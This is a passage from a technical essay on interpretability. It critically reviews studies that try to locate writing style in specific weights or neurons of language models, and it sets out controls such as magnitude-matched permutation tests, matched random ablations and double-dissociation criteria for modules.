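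Super weights are a source of these activations. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) find them by running the model once, without a dataset, and looking for a Down matrix where one input and one output both spike. The output is $y_i = \sum_k W_{ik}a_k$, so if $y_i$ and $a_j$ are both huge, $W_{ij}$ is the likely cause. Deleting $W_{ij}$ shows whether the model depends on it.

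A large weight isn't necessarily critical. Apple reports that removing thousands of other outlier weights, some of them larger than the super weight, does only marginal harm. Subramanian and colleagues reproduced the collapse in five models by removing the weights at the coordinates Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, removing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect. The measured damage also depends on the test. Removing OLMo-7B's super weights raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy under log-likelihood scoring fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

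A broken model can imitate a change of style on some measures. Apple found that the spike from a super weight suppresses stopwords, common words such as "the" and "of", and that deleting the weight makes them much more likely. A count of function words, which researchers often use to identify authors, would register a large shift. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) reports a similar trap in Qwen3-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. Deleting its super weights made the model more likely to end its message at once, which a length measure would record as brevity. (This is a company blog post with small tests. The other mixture-of-experts models in it did not collapse when Wesel deleted their candidate super weights.)

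A few neurons can be as critical to a model as its super weights. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72B model raised perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude. In three models of about 70B parameters, masking critical neurons ruined performance on all seven benchmarks tested.

Differences in weight size can make scores change gradually with depth. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 models, the weights in matrices that write to the residual stream grow with depth, while the weights in those that read from it stay constant or shrink early on. Since the score $|g_j\theta_j|$ includes the weight, equal gradients would give later writing matrices higher scores. The growth was much weaker in the two largest GPT-2 models, so the size of this bias has to be measured in each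 model.

### Two early maps and what followed

Engineers who compress models have long needed to know which weights are sensitive. Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues (2023), in *SpQR*, wanted to store most weights with three or four bits and keep the sensitive ones, usually about 1%, at full precision. They defined sensitivity as the smallest error that rounding a weight must cause in its layer's output if all the other weights may shift to compensate. For inputs $X$ this is proportional to

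$$\frac{(w_{ij} - \operatorname{round}(w_{ij}))^2}{\left[(XX^{\top})^{-1}\right]_{jj}}.$$

Allowing compensation deals with correlated weights, at least within a layer. But the denominator is the same for every weight in column $j$, so a column can stand out entirely because of its input.

Dettmers and colleagues' maps of LLaMA-65B showed several patterns of sensitive weights. Some columns were sensitive throughout, which they connect with outlier features, unusually large inputs that earlier work had found. Some rows were sensitive in whole or in part. Stripes 128 weights wide matched single attention heads. A pattern repeating every 64 weights came from rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating parts of the Q and K vectors at different frequencies. Isolated sensitive weights also appeared, more often towards the right edge of the matrices. They think this last pattern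 is probably an artefact, because their algorithm works through the columns from left to right and the last ones absorb the accumulated error. The patterns therefore came from the data, the architecture and probably the scoring procedure, and the study did not examine style.

In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that language ability depends on. They continued training Llama-2 on six languages, with 100,000 samples each, and summed $|g_j\theta_j|$ (the absolute value of gradient times weight) for every weight during training. They then deleted the highest-scoring 3% of each matrix. In the 7B model, this raised perplexity on Arabic from 6.8 to about 127,000, compared with 7.9 after deleting a random 3%. Perplexity also rose sharply on the other languages. Zhang and colleagues call these weights a core linguistic region,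 and their heatmaps show them concentrated in certain rows and columns.

Random weights are a weak control for this claim. The score is higher for large weights with large inputs, so the top 3% differs from a random 3% in much more than its relation to language. Zhang and colleagues noticed part of this problem when they found that two coordinates in each model mattered far more than the rest (1512 and 2533 in the 7B version, 2100 and 4743 in the 13B). Resetting a single normalisation weight at coordinate 2100 raised the 13B model's perplexity from 5.9 to 83,224. When they removed the three most important dimensions from the 13B model's attention and Down matrices, perplexity rose to 37,344, but only to 77.5 when they left the two outlier coordinates alone. That is still serious damage, so other weights in the region matter too, though the outliers account for most of the collapse.

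Later work found the same coordinates without looking for language. Apple's list places the super weight of Llama-2-7B in row 2533 and that of Llama-2-13B in row 4743. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, looked only at the size of the attention weights, which requires no input text. They flagged a coordinate in a matrix when the norm of its weights was more than four standard deviations above average. In Llama-2-7B, they flagged 2533 in the Q matrices of all 32 layers and 1512 in all 32 O matrices. So the most conspicuous parts of the "linguistic region" are general outliers of the model.

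Another result from Zhang and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They took the top 1% of weights for each of the six languages and removed from the Russian set every weight that also appeared in another language's set. This should discard most general outliers. Deleting the remaining weights raised the 7B model's perplexity on Russian from 12.1 to 41.4 and on Ukrainian from 9.4 to 22.6, while perplexity on nine other languages rose by only 2% to 10%. The filter is imperfect, because a weight in the top 0.9% for Russian and the top 1.1% for Spanish would count as Russian only. Still, general outliers could hardly cause such a selective loss.

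It is less clear what the model lost. Deleting the corresponding Arabic set raised the average probability of answering "A" on an Arabic multiple-choice test from 0.36 to 0.64, and accuracy on questions where "A" was wrong fell from 25.6% to 1.5%. A strong preference for one letter would produce much of that fall even if the model understood the questions as well as before. The test also involved language rather than style, but the subtraction would transfer easily to letters, recipes, news reports and source code, as long as the sample texts covered the same facts.

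### A permutation test for one suspicious column

In a hypothetical example, a researcher maps a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and marks the 1,000 weights that most affect the choice between letters and stories. The average column contains $1{,}000/4{,}096 \approx 0.24$ marked weights, but one column contains 60.

The simplest null model scatters 1,000 marks at random over the 16.8 million positions. The researcher repeats this many times and records the count in the fullest column each time, because the real column was noticed for being the fullest. Each column's count is roughly Poisson with mean 0.24, and the fullest column usually has three or four marks. The chance that it has 60 is below $10^{-100}$.

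This result rules out an even scatter, but there was little reason to expect one, because a small difference in scale strongly affects which weights reach the top 1,000. Suppose every score is the absolute value of a normal variable, with the same scale in every column except one, where the scores are 1.65 times as large. The cutoff for the top 1,000 is then about 4.03 standard deviations out for the ordinary columns, but only $4.03/1.65 \approx 2.44$ for the large one. About 1.46% of that column's weights pass the cutoff, which is 60 out of 4,096. An input that is typically 65% stronger than the others would therefore be enough to create the cluster.

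A better null model keeps the magnitudes where they are. For each weight, the researcher computes

$$m_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the typical size of input $j$ on ordinary text. This number contains no information about letters or stories. The researcher sorts all the weights into bins by $m_{ij}$, counts the marked weights in each bin, and then repeatedly draws the same number at random from each bin. Suppose the top bin holds 5,000 weights, 400 of them in the suspicious column, and 750 of the 1,000 marked weights come from that bin. The random draws will on average put

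$$750 \times \frac{400}{5{,}000} = 60$$

marked weights in the column, with a standard deviation of about 7. The apparent cluster has gone, because magnitude alone predicts it. If the column held only 100 of the 5,000 weights, the draws would average 15 with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and 60 would remain far outside the expected range. (Shuffling scores within each column, which also preserves magnitudes, would be useless here, since every column would keep its own count.)

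Matching on magnitude can remove too much. A neuron's output weights may have grown large because the neuron is important for letters, and matching then removes part of the real effect. Shuffling the labels avoids this. With 50 pairs of texts, each a letter and a story about the same facts, the researcher computes one gradient difference per pair, then gives each difference a random sign, which randomly swaps the labels within pairs, and rebuilds the map. This preserves the weights, activations, depth and normalisation, and breaks only the link to genre. Each shuffle recombines the gradient differences already computed, so it needs no further runs of the model. If the column still collects about 60 marks after shuffling, it responds to almost any difference between texts.

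Even if the column passes both tests, the 60 weights would be evidence about one neuron, not 60 separate findings, because all the weights in a column of the Down matrix multiply the same neuron's activity.

### Applying the tests to the Zephyr screen

Hu and colleagues swept directly over weights and reported changes of genre. They found that blocks that produced verse when perturbed formed a cluster, tending to share rows across different matrices and layers. In the O and Down matrices, this kind of cluster would remain however the neurons were renumbered. But they did not compare it with a null model that preserves magnitudes.

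Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and Apple lists Mistral's super weight in row 2070 of an early Down matrix. With blocks of 64 rows counted from zero, that row falls in the band from 2048 to 2111. If the verse-writing blocks concentrate in this band, their shared rows probably reflect an outlier coordinate that affects all of the model's output. If they lie elsewhere, the next step is to compare their rows with others whose weights are about as large. The same test can be run on Llama-2-7b, whose altered blocks also clustered by row and whose outlier coordinates, 1512 and 2533, are already known.

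## Testing whether the located weights are specific to style

A set of weights that passes both permutation tests responds to the difference between letters and stories more than its magnitude would predict. But removing the set might not make the model's letters worse, or it might harm recipes and arithmetic just as much. To find out, a researcher has to change these weights, make similar changes to other weights, and compare the results.

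### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of weights is necessary for a style if the model loses the style without it. The set is sufficient if changing only those weights gives the style to a model that lacks it. If either of two layers can make a text formal on its own, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If one layer detects a request for formality and another acts on it, both are necessary but neither is sufficient.

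Both properties can be matters of degree. Let $\theta_1$ be a model with the style, $\theta_0$ a version without it, and $S$ a measure of the style. For a set of weights $A$, define

$$N(A) = \frac{S(\theta_1) - S(\theta_1 \text{ with } A \text{ from } \theta_0)}{S(\theta_1) - S(\theta_0)}, \qquad F(A) = \frac{S(\theta_0 \text{ with } A \text{ from } \theta_1) - S(\theta_0)}{S(\theta_1) - S(\theta_0)}.$$

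$N$ is the share of the style that the model loses when $A$ reverts, and $F$ is the share that $A$ supplies on its own. In the first example, $N = 0$ and $F = 1$ for each layer, and in the second, $N = 1$ and $F = 0$. Sun and colleagues measured something close to $F$ with their weight transplants.

*HyperStyler* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case similar to the first example. Its system rewrites text in a given author's style by adjusting the MLP blocks and the attention to the source text in the decoder of T5-large, an older type of language model. On Reddit posts, a combined score for style and preserved meaning rose from 0.088 for the underlying model to 0.418 with both adjustments. Adjusting only the attention gave 0.409, and adjusting only the MLP blocks gave 0.408, so either adjustment alone produced about 97% of the gain. Someone who had tried only the MLP blocks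 might have concluded that authors' styles are located there.

Even if removing a set of weights destroys a function, removing other sets may do the same. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) describes a search for weights whose removal suppresses chosen facts. Searches for the same facts with different random seeds found sets that overlapped by only 3–4% on average, counting shared weights as a fraction of all the weights in either set. Two random sets that each cover a fraction $q$ of the weights overlap by about $q/(2-q)$, which is 1% when $q$ is 2%, so some of this overlap may be chance. Searches for whole neurons found sets that overlapped by 34–44%, but those sets were larger and suppressed the facts less reliably. The study didn't examine style, but a search for style weights could have the same problem, and running it with several seeds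 would show whether it does.

### Comparison with matched random sets

Removing any large set of weights does some harm, so the control is to remove many random sets in the same way as the located one. Each random set matches the located set in weight magnitude and in the number of weights from each matrix of each layer. In this invented example, the first two columns give the share of requests that produce a coherent text of the right kind.

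| Weights removed | Letters | Recipes | Correct sums |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90% | 92% | 80% |
| Located set | 45% | 86% | 74% |
| Matched random sets (average of 99) | 84% | 86% | 75% |

Removing the located set lowers the share of letters by 45 points, while removing a random set lowers it by 6 on average. If none of the 99 random sets lowers it by 45 points or more, the p-value is $(1+0)/(1+99) = 0.01$. Removing the located set also lowers results on recipes by 6 points, but the random sets lower them just as much, so this loss doesn't suggest that recipes depend on the located set in particular. This comparison only works if the tests of other abilities can detect small losses.

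Comparing the selected neurons with matched random sets changed how the results of one grammar study were interpreted. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made ungrammatical versions of 50,000 sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using a model's internal activations. To test whether this information was concentrated in a few neurons, they used a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, kept between 0.01% and 0.5% of the neurons (here, entries of the hidden states across all layers), and retrained the probe on those alone.

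The probe worked well with about ten selected neurons, but Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on random subsets of the same size, with 30 seeds, also picked up much of the signal. The selected neurons had a larger advantage when the subsets were smaller. Wang and colleagues conclude that grammatical information is spread across most layers, with a disproportionate share in a few neurons.

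The selected neurons were the best ten or so out of roughly 100,000, so they would outperform a random ten even if the amount of information varied only moderately from neuron to neuron. A probe also shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it when it writes. Still, the results from random subsets rule out the possibility that only ten neurons encode grammar. Studies of style need the same comparison between selected and random subsets.

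### New prompts, several strengths and an output-only baseline

A set of weights chosen for its effect on 50 prompts will usually have a smaller effect on 50 new ones, just as the noisy models selected on Countdown did less well on new problems. The weights also need testing against other styles, because a search that contrasts letters with stories may find weights that matter for stories rather than letters. Weights that matter for letters should still matter when letters are contrasted with recipes or news reports.

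Complete removal gives only one point on a dose curve. To draw the whole curve, a researcher multiplies the chosen weights by $1-t$ and raises $t$ from 0 to 1. Suppose removing half of set A's strength reduces letters by 10 points and removing all of it reduces them by 20, while the figures for set B are 2 and 40. Which set matters more then depends on $t$. If B's large effect appears only after the text starts to lose coherence, it probably reflects damage to the model. Plotting style against coherence instead of $t$ shows whether this happens.

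Damaging a model can improve its score on some measures of style. Shin and colleagues also tried adjusting the decoder's self-attention, which is its attention to its own earlier output, and the model produced broken sentences. On their measures, this version scored 0.969 for distance from the source author's style, compared with 0.818 for the working system, but only 0.016 for closeness to the target author, compared with 0.152. Movement away from a style is therefore much weaker evidence of style-specific weights than movement towards a particular style.

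The remaining control is a fixed list of favoured words. For each text $x$, let $p_x$ be the original model's next-token probabilities and $p'_x$ those of the model with altered weights. The researcher fits one fixed logit bias to the original model so that its new probabilities $q_x$ come as close as possible to $p'_x$ on half the prompts. On the other half, the share of the change that the bias explains is

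$$E = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p'_x \,\|\, q_x)}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p'_x \,\|\, p_x)}.$$

If $E$ is 0.9, a list of favoured words accounts for 90% of the change in the predictions, and the location of the altered weights explains little about style. A low $E$ doesn't rule out a simple word bias as the cause, because a bias that acts only on the first token can still change the genre of the whole text. The researcher should therefore also generate texts with each kind of bias and count how many are letters.

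### Literary neurons in GPT-2

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, looked for neurons responsible for literary prose in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019 with 24 layers. He compared each neuron's average activity on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on an imitation of the same length by GPT-4. In the last eight layers, 27,122 of the 32,768 neurons differed between the two texts at $p < 0.05$. If no neuron responded differently to the two texts, about 5%, or 1,638, would pass this test by chance.

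Far more neurons pass than chance would predict, which is evidence against a small site. Because 83% pass, a random set of 50 neurons would include about 41 "literary" ones on average. If a single property of the text, such as its share of short words, affects the residual stream, thousands of neurons that read from the stream will respond to it.

The threshold was also easy to pass. Enkhbayar had 156 passages from Melville and 153 from GPT-4. For samples of this size, the test statistic is roughly

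$$t \approx d\,\sqrt{\frac{156 \times 153}{156 + 153}} \approx 8.8\,d,$$

where $d$ is the difference between the averages in standard deviations. A neuron therefore needs a $d$ of only about 0.22 to reach $p < 0.05$. The paper describes a far stricter threshold, which corrects for the number of neurons, but the count of 27,122 doesn't use it.

The sample size is also doubtful. A text of 14,000 words has roughly 19,000 tokens, which would give about 50 passages of 512 tokens with an overlap of 128, as the paper describes. Getting 156 passages requires steps of roughly 128 tokens, so that neighbouring passages share three quarters of their text. The test treats passages as independent, so that much overlap would make its p-values much too small. Comparing the first half of *Bartleby* with the second half would be a better baseline. If half the neurons differ there too, many of the 27,122 respond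 to any change in the text.

The reported effect sizes conflict as well. The abstract and main text report a largest $d$ of about 1.4, in layer 18, while the tables list a largest $d$ of 3.12, in layer 21, and 853 neurons above 1. Those 853 neurons would be a more selective starting point than 27,122, but only if the tables are correct.

Enkhbayar then tested whether the neurons affect what the model writes. He set the activity of selected neurons in layer 21 to zero and scored the output for short words, sentence length and comma density. The score fell by 13.4% with one neuron off, barely changed with two, and fell by 8.0% with five. It rose by 10.8% with 10 off, 14.0% with 20 and 25.7% with 50. He concludes that neurons that respond to literary text may interfere with writing it.

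In his steering experiments, Enkhbayar took the 20 neurons in each layer that were most selective for Melville and multiplied their activity by 2.5. Average word length fell from 5.24 to 4.62 characters, sentences grew from 18.4 to 21.8 words, and comma density rose by 37%. He takes this as a successful shift towards Melville's style. But switching these neurons off also moved the text in the direction he counts as literary. If their activity makes the prose more literary, switching them off should have made it less so.

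One possible explanation is that the two experiments used different sets of neurons, and zeroing and amplifying need not have opposite effects. Random variation could also be large, since the score fell, recovered and fell again as Enkhbayar switched off the first five neurons. Or almost any strong disturbance might push GPT-2 towards short words and long sentences full of commas, which would raise the score. Zeroing and amplifying many random sets of 50 neurons with similar typical activity would help decide between these explanations, but Enkhbayar reports no such control. In a test of the top ten neurons, the one whose removal lowered the score most is also missing from his list of the twenty most discriminating neurons.

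His prompts also weaken the test, because they come from *Bartleby*, the story he had used to select the neurons. In the sample he prints, the unsteered model continues the opening almost word for word, probably because it had memorised the passage, so steering can hardly make the text more like Melville. On prompts with modern settings or in other genres, the reported change was 15–20%, down from 25–30%. This suggests that steering has some effect beyond the story, but it doesn't show that these particular neurons are special.

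### Style neurons and personality masks

Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, faced a similar problem when a method for finding language-specific neurons selected nearly the same neurons for opposite styles. Almost 95% of the neurons for Democratic and Republican text overlapped. They therefore ranked LLaMA-3's neurons by their activity on each style, took the top few thousand from each ranking, and dropped those that appeared in both.

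Next, they had the model rewrite texts in the opposite style with the neurons specific to the source style, the target style or both switched off. They used a classifier to measure how often the result was in the target style.

| Rewriting task | None off | Source off | Both off | Target off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Impolite to polite | 79.5% | 80.1% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Polite to impolite | 14.8% | 19.4% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
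| Informal to formal | 80.0% | 80.5% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
| Formal to informal | 11.2% | 13.6% | 9.3% | 8.5% |

Switching off the target-style neurons reduced accuracy in all four tasks, while switching off the source-style neurons slightly increased it. Together, these results are better evidence that the neurons are specific to style than a drop alone would be, because general damage would not normally raise accuracy.

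Damage to the model could still explain most of the pattern. Perplexity rose whenever Lai and colleagues switched neurons off. On the impolite-to-polite task, it rose from 105 to 127 with the source neurons off, 131 with both off and 136 with the target neurons off. Accuracy fell in that order, and the same holds for the other three tasks. Only the small accuracy gains over the intact model clearly need another explanation. Switching off random sets of neurons that raise perplexity by the same amounts would show how much accuracy falls from damage alone.

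The location of the neurons is also uncertain. Lai and colleagues found far more style neurons in the last few layers, especially the final one, and call these "style layers". But they appear to have ranked neurons from all layers in one list by the size of their activity. If activity tends to be larger in the last layers, neurons from those layers will be over-represented at the top of the list for any pair of texts. Ranking neurons within each layer would remove this bias. Lai and colleagues also report that switching neurons off sometimes produced strings of target-style words rather than fluent sentences. Neurons close to the output could produce this effect by making certain words more likely, so a fitted logit bias would be an especially useful comparison.

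In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study weights instead of neurons. They argue that a model already contains separate subnetworks for different personas, and that one can extract them by deleting other weights. A persona affects what a model says as well as how it says it, so their results are only indirectly about style.

For each persona, they run the model on a small set of examples and score each weight by its size times the average size of its input. This score is like the magnitude $m_{ij}$ in the test of the suspicious column. They keep the highest-scoring weights in every row of every matrix and set the rest to zero. For opposed personas, they also use a variant that favours weights whose inputs differ between the two.

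The score does not measure whether a weight affects the persona. A weight's size is the same for every persona, so the basic masks can differ only where a change in typical inputs reorders weights near the cutoff. In Llama-2-13B, masks for opposite ends of four personality scales differed at only 0.75% to 1.34% of positions on average. Any two collections of text would produce some difference, so the natural control is to build two masks from separate halves of the introvert examples. If those also differ at 1% of positions, the difference between introvert and extrovert masks is no larger than sampling alone would produce.

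Even 1% of 13 billion weights is 130 million. The masks also can't show whether a persona sits in a single layer, because the procedure keeps the same proportion of every row. Ye and colleagues found slightly larger differences in the MLP blocks than in attention (1.44% against 1.28% for introverts and extroverts). They infer that personas depend mainly on the MLP blocks, but a gap this small supports only the weaker claim that personas depend slightly more on the MLP blocks than on attention.

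On power-seeking questions, the best masked version of Llama-2-13B scored 56.5% for agreement with the persona, compared with 41.0% for prompting and 64.0% for fine-tuning. This shows that deleting many weights can elicit the persona. One could test whether the distinctive 1% is responsible by deleting from the complete model only the weights that one persona's mask keeps and the opposite mask drops. The control would be to delete the same number of matched weights that both masks keep.

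### Where author-style edits work best

Researchers using language models to imitate authors' styles have found that editing the middle layers works well. Popp and colleagues added their hand-made style vectors to different layers of Qwen3-4B, which has 36. On their validation set, the classifier attributed 36.0% of abstracts to the right author with vectors in layers 18–20, 35.0% with vectors in layers 20–22, and 2.5% with vectors in all 36 layers. The first two results differ by only two abstracts out of 203, so they are weak evidence about which middle layers are best.

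The collapse to 2.5% seems to result from changing the activations too much. Popp and colleagues used the same vector strength in all three tests, but the model received twelve times as many vectors when they edited every layer. Where they measured it, one vector was roughly a third as long as the activation it altered. They suggest that these shifts accumulate until the activations no longer resemble anything from training. Using weaker vectors when editing every layer would make the comparison fairer.

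Vectors from a trained network, which could learn a suitable strength for each layer, did not collapse, reaching 35.0% when applied to all 36 layers and 34.0% when applied only to layers 18–20. However, the narrower edit gave better prose. A language model judge preferred its abstracts to the authors' originals in 97.5% of comparisons, compared with 89.6% for the edit to all layers. Popp and colleagues conclude that "localization is a property of the intervention".

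All of these scores except the 2.5% are also within about five points of the 31.0% that the model scored on the test set without information about the author's style. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that their trained edits might only be making abstracts look more human, and that they lack a control for this. A simple control would be to give the model another author's vector. If the score for the intended author stays just as high, the intended author's own vector isn't specific to that author.

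In *AuthorMix*, Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026) used training to choose the layers. They trained a LoRA adapter for each of ten authors with plenty of text. To imitate a new author, they combined a few of these adapters, with a separate coefficient for each adapter in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. They adjusted the coefficients with reinforcement learning to maximise a joint score for style and preserved meaning. Averaged over ten new authors, the coefficients were highest in layers 14–21, small and of mixed sign in layers 0–10, and mostly negative in layers 24–31, but they varied widely between authors.

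Thillainathan and colleagues take this to show that the most important information about style is in the middle layers. But a coefficient multiplies an adapter's weight change, and that change may already be larger in some layers than in others. The negative coefficients in the late layers are also hard to reconcile with their reading, because we would expect coefficients near zero if those layers had little to do with style. A negative coefficient subtracts the adapter's change, and because the joint score includes meaning, this could correct losses of meaning, style or both.

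When Thillainathan and colleagues allowed only coefficients of zero or more, the joint score fell from 0.34 to 0.01. They conclude that suppressing adapters in some layers with negative coefficients is essential, but the drop doesn't establish this. A single unmixed adapter needs no negative coefficients and scores about 0.17, so training must have missed much better solutions. A search method that doesn't use gradients left most coefficients near zero and still scored 0.27, which also suggests that only part of the score depends on the pattern across layers.

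These studies point to the middle layers, while Lai and colleagues and Enkhbayar point to late ones. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, identified neurons as early as the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to general properties of the surrounding text. One distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, with words such as "colour" and "organisation" pushing its activity one way and "color" and "organization" pushing it the other. Gibson did not test whether the neuron affects the spelling of what the model writes.

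The findings need not conflict, because the best layer for adding a style vector may not contain the weights that produce the style. Suppose weights in layer 5 detect that a text should be formal and write a signal to the residual stream, and weights in layer 25 turn that signal into word choices. Adding the signal as a vector could then work at any layer between them, and layer 15 might work best even if none of its weights are involved in formality. Popp and colleagues suggest that later layers reshape a vector added early, while a vector added late has too few layers left to turn it into words. This would explain why the middle layers are a good place to intervene without implying that style is stored there.

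Many researchers studying facts in language models had checked where a fact was stored by editing that place and seeing whether the model's answer changed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that this check has led to misleading interpretations. A successful edit doesn't show that stronger localisation gives better edits, that the edit has to be in that place, or that no other place would work better. The paper sets out to test the connection between localisation and editing directly, including whether edits elsewhere can work better. In research on style, the trained vectors of Popp and colleagues come closest to such a test, since they worked about as well in three layers as in all 36. A fuller test would first measure how much the model's normal formality depends on each layer, then edit every layer with the same loss of coherence, and compare the ranking of layers by dependence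 with their ranking by how well the edits worked.

### Repair after damage

A function that disappears when someone removes certain weights may come back through other weights. The experimenter who zeroed OLMo-1B's super weight later tried to repair the model by freezing the damaged weights and training only a vector of changes to the row that had contained the deleted weight. He trained this vector to make the model's logits match those of the undamaged version. After 400 steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2 (it was 17.4 before the damage), undoing about 93% of the increase in average loss.

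The training spread its changes over the row rather than simply restoring the deleted weight, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the model clearly worse. The deleted weight had been necessary in the original model, but other weights in its row could largely replace it. The experimenter describes the repair as a distributed circuit, but he trained only one row, so the experiment can't show how far an unrestricted repair would have spread. All the changed weights write to the same coordinate of the residual stream as the deleted one. Training a different row of the same matrix would show whether that coordinate matters.

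The experiment measured general language ability, but a similar one could test a set of weights that seems necessary for writing letters. The researcher sets those weights to zero, keeps them there, and briefly trains the rest of the model on ordinary text that includes no correspondence. If the model can write letters again, the knowledge it needs to do so must still be in the remaining weights. The removed weights may have given access to that knowledge, or removing them may only have disrupted activations that other weights depend on.

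If the ability doesn't return, the next step is to add example letters to the training and count how many the model needs to recover it. Models with matched random sets of weights removed should get the same training. If they recover after 50 letters and the model without the located set needs 5,000, the located weights probably held something specific to letters. If both recover after 50, the rest of the network still had the ability, and the located weights at most made it easier to use.

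## When separate locations count as modules

Suppose a located set of weights passes every test so far: removing it takes away most of the model's ability to write letters, removing matched random sets does little harm, and the model is slow to relearn the skill. The set is then specific to letters, at least compared with the other functions tested. It counts as a letter module only if removing it also leaves the model's other abilities largely intact, and if damage to some other part can impair, say, recipes while sparing letters. A stricter definition also requires the module's weights to connect more strongly with each other than with the rest of the network.

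### Functional and structural modularity

The conditions about damage define functional modularity, and the condition about connections defines structural modularity. One measure of structural modularity is conductance. If neurons are the points of a graph and the strength of the connection between two neurons is the weight of the edge joining them, the conductance of a set $S$ is

$$\text{conductance}(S) = \frac{\text{strength of connections leaving } S}{2 \times \text{strength inside } S + \text{strength leaving } S}.$$

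If 100 neurons have connections with a total strength of 500 among themselves and 250 to the rest of the network, their conductance is $250/1{,}250 = 0.2$. A random set of 100 neurons out of 100,000 would have a conductance close to 1, because nearly all its connections lead outside the set.

In a transformer, neurons in the same MLP block have no direct connections to each other, since each one reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. A set of neurons within one layer therefore has a conductance of 1, however specialised it is, and only a set that spans several layers can be a structural module. Attention also complicates graph measures because it moves information between tokens in a pattern that depends on the text. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 forum post about Meta's OPT models, rejects these measures largely because attention is hard to represent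 as a graph.

A functional module need not be a structural one. Three hundred neurons in layer 20 might be active only when the text is a letter, with each making a small, separate contribution. A tightly connected group of neurons that tracks grammatical subjects would be a structural module, but it would be used in every genre.

The average loss across other genres can hide collateral damage. If removing a set lowers the score for one of 20 other genres by 60 points and leaves the other 19 unchanged, the average loss is only 3 points, even though the set clearly supports two genres. The largest loss in any other genre is a better guide, provided the tests use enough outputs that chance doesn't determine which loss is largest.

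### Double dissociation

The standard evidence for functional modules comes from studies of brain damage. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria gives the reading scores of two patients with deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people often misread a word as one with a related meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree".

| Patient | Abstract words read correctly | Concrete words read correctly |
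|---|---:|---:|
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| PW | 13% | 67% |

Each patient alone shows a single dissociation, which might only mean that one kind of word is harder. But CAV did worse on concrete words than on abstract ones, and PW showed the opposite pattern, so difficulty cannot explain both results. The traditional explanation for this double dissociation is that the brain has separate modules for the two kinds of word and each patient has damage to a different one.

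Each of the two perturbed models has to do better than the other on one task. Suppose a model with light noise writes 60% of the letters and 80% of the recipes that users request, while a model with heavy noise writes 40% and 20%. The first model does better on recipes than on letters and the second does the reverse, but the second does worse than the first on both tasks. One shared resource could produce this pattern if letters decline steadily as the resource shrinks, while recipes hold up for longer and then collapse. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact. The patients CAV and PW meet the requirement, since CAV is better than PW at abstract words and worse at concrete ones.

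### How a distributed network can produce one

Even a full crossover may not indicate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, reproduced the dissociation between abstract and concrete words in an artificial network trained on 40 words. The network converted spelling to meaning and meaning to sound. It represented meanings as patterns over 98 features, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. Ten "clean-up" units received the meaning pattern and sent activity back, pulling a rough pattern towards a learned one.

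Cutting connections between the spelling units and the next layer mainly impaired performance on abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired performance on concrete words. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word. The clean-up units helped more with concrete words, which had richer patterns, so abstract words depended more on the connections from the spelling units.

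Bullinaria replies that this is mostly a dispute about terminology. The two locations do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and whether to call them modules depends on the definition. But the distinction matters for style, because calling the direct route "the module for abstract words" misdescribes what it does.

A language model could easily have the same organisation. Suppose one set of weights tracks nesting, such as open brackets and indentation, and another tracks who "I" and "you" refer to. Removing the first set would ruin the model's source code but mostly spare its letters, and removing the second would do the reverse. The result would be a double dissociation between code and letters in a model with no module for either genre. Testing more genres would reveal this, because removing the first set should also damage legal text with deeply nested clauses, and removing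 the second should also damage dialogue.

Bullinaria also asks whether a network can produce a double dissociation when every part contributes to every task. He trained small networks on regular items, which all follow one rule, and irregular items, which follow none. Removing units or connections, scaling down all the weights, and adding noise to the weights had similar effects. Regular items survived more damage than irregular ones, and items that appeared often in training survived more than rare ones. Regularity or frequency alone produces only a single dissociation.

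Together, the two factors can reverse which items are impaired more as damage increases. When irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, light damage mostly impaired the regular items and heavy damage mostly impaired the irregular ones. The balance also depended on whether Bullinaria removed units or connections. By comparing particular amounts of these two types of damage, he obtained a strong double dissociation from a fully distributed network.

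Genres differ in regularity and frequency. A recipe follows a tighter template than a story, and training data probably contain far more news reports than personal letters. A researcher who compares the effect of noise on one genre with the effect of deletion on another could therefore find a crossover even if the model has no modules. It is safer to use the same type of perturbation on both sets of weights and to compare whole damage curves.

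Small networks can also produce an artefact when one unit supplies most of the input to an output. That unit behaves like a module by itself, and removing it can produce a dissociation in any direction. Bullinaria found that these effects disappeared as networks grew and each contribution became small compared with the total. Large language models may still show them, because a single super weight or critical neuron can have an enormous effect.

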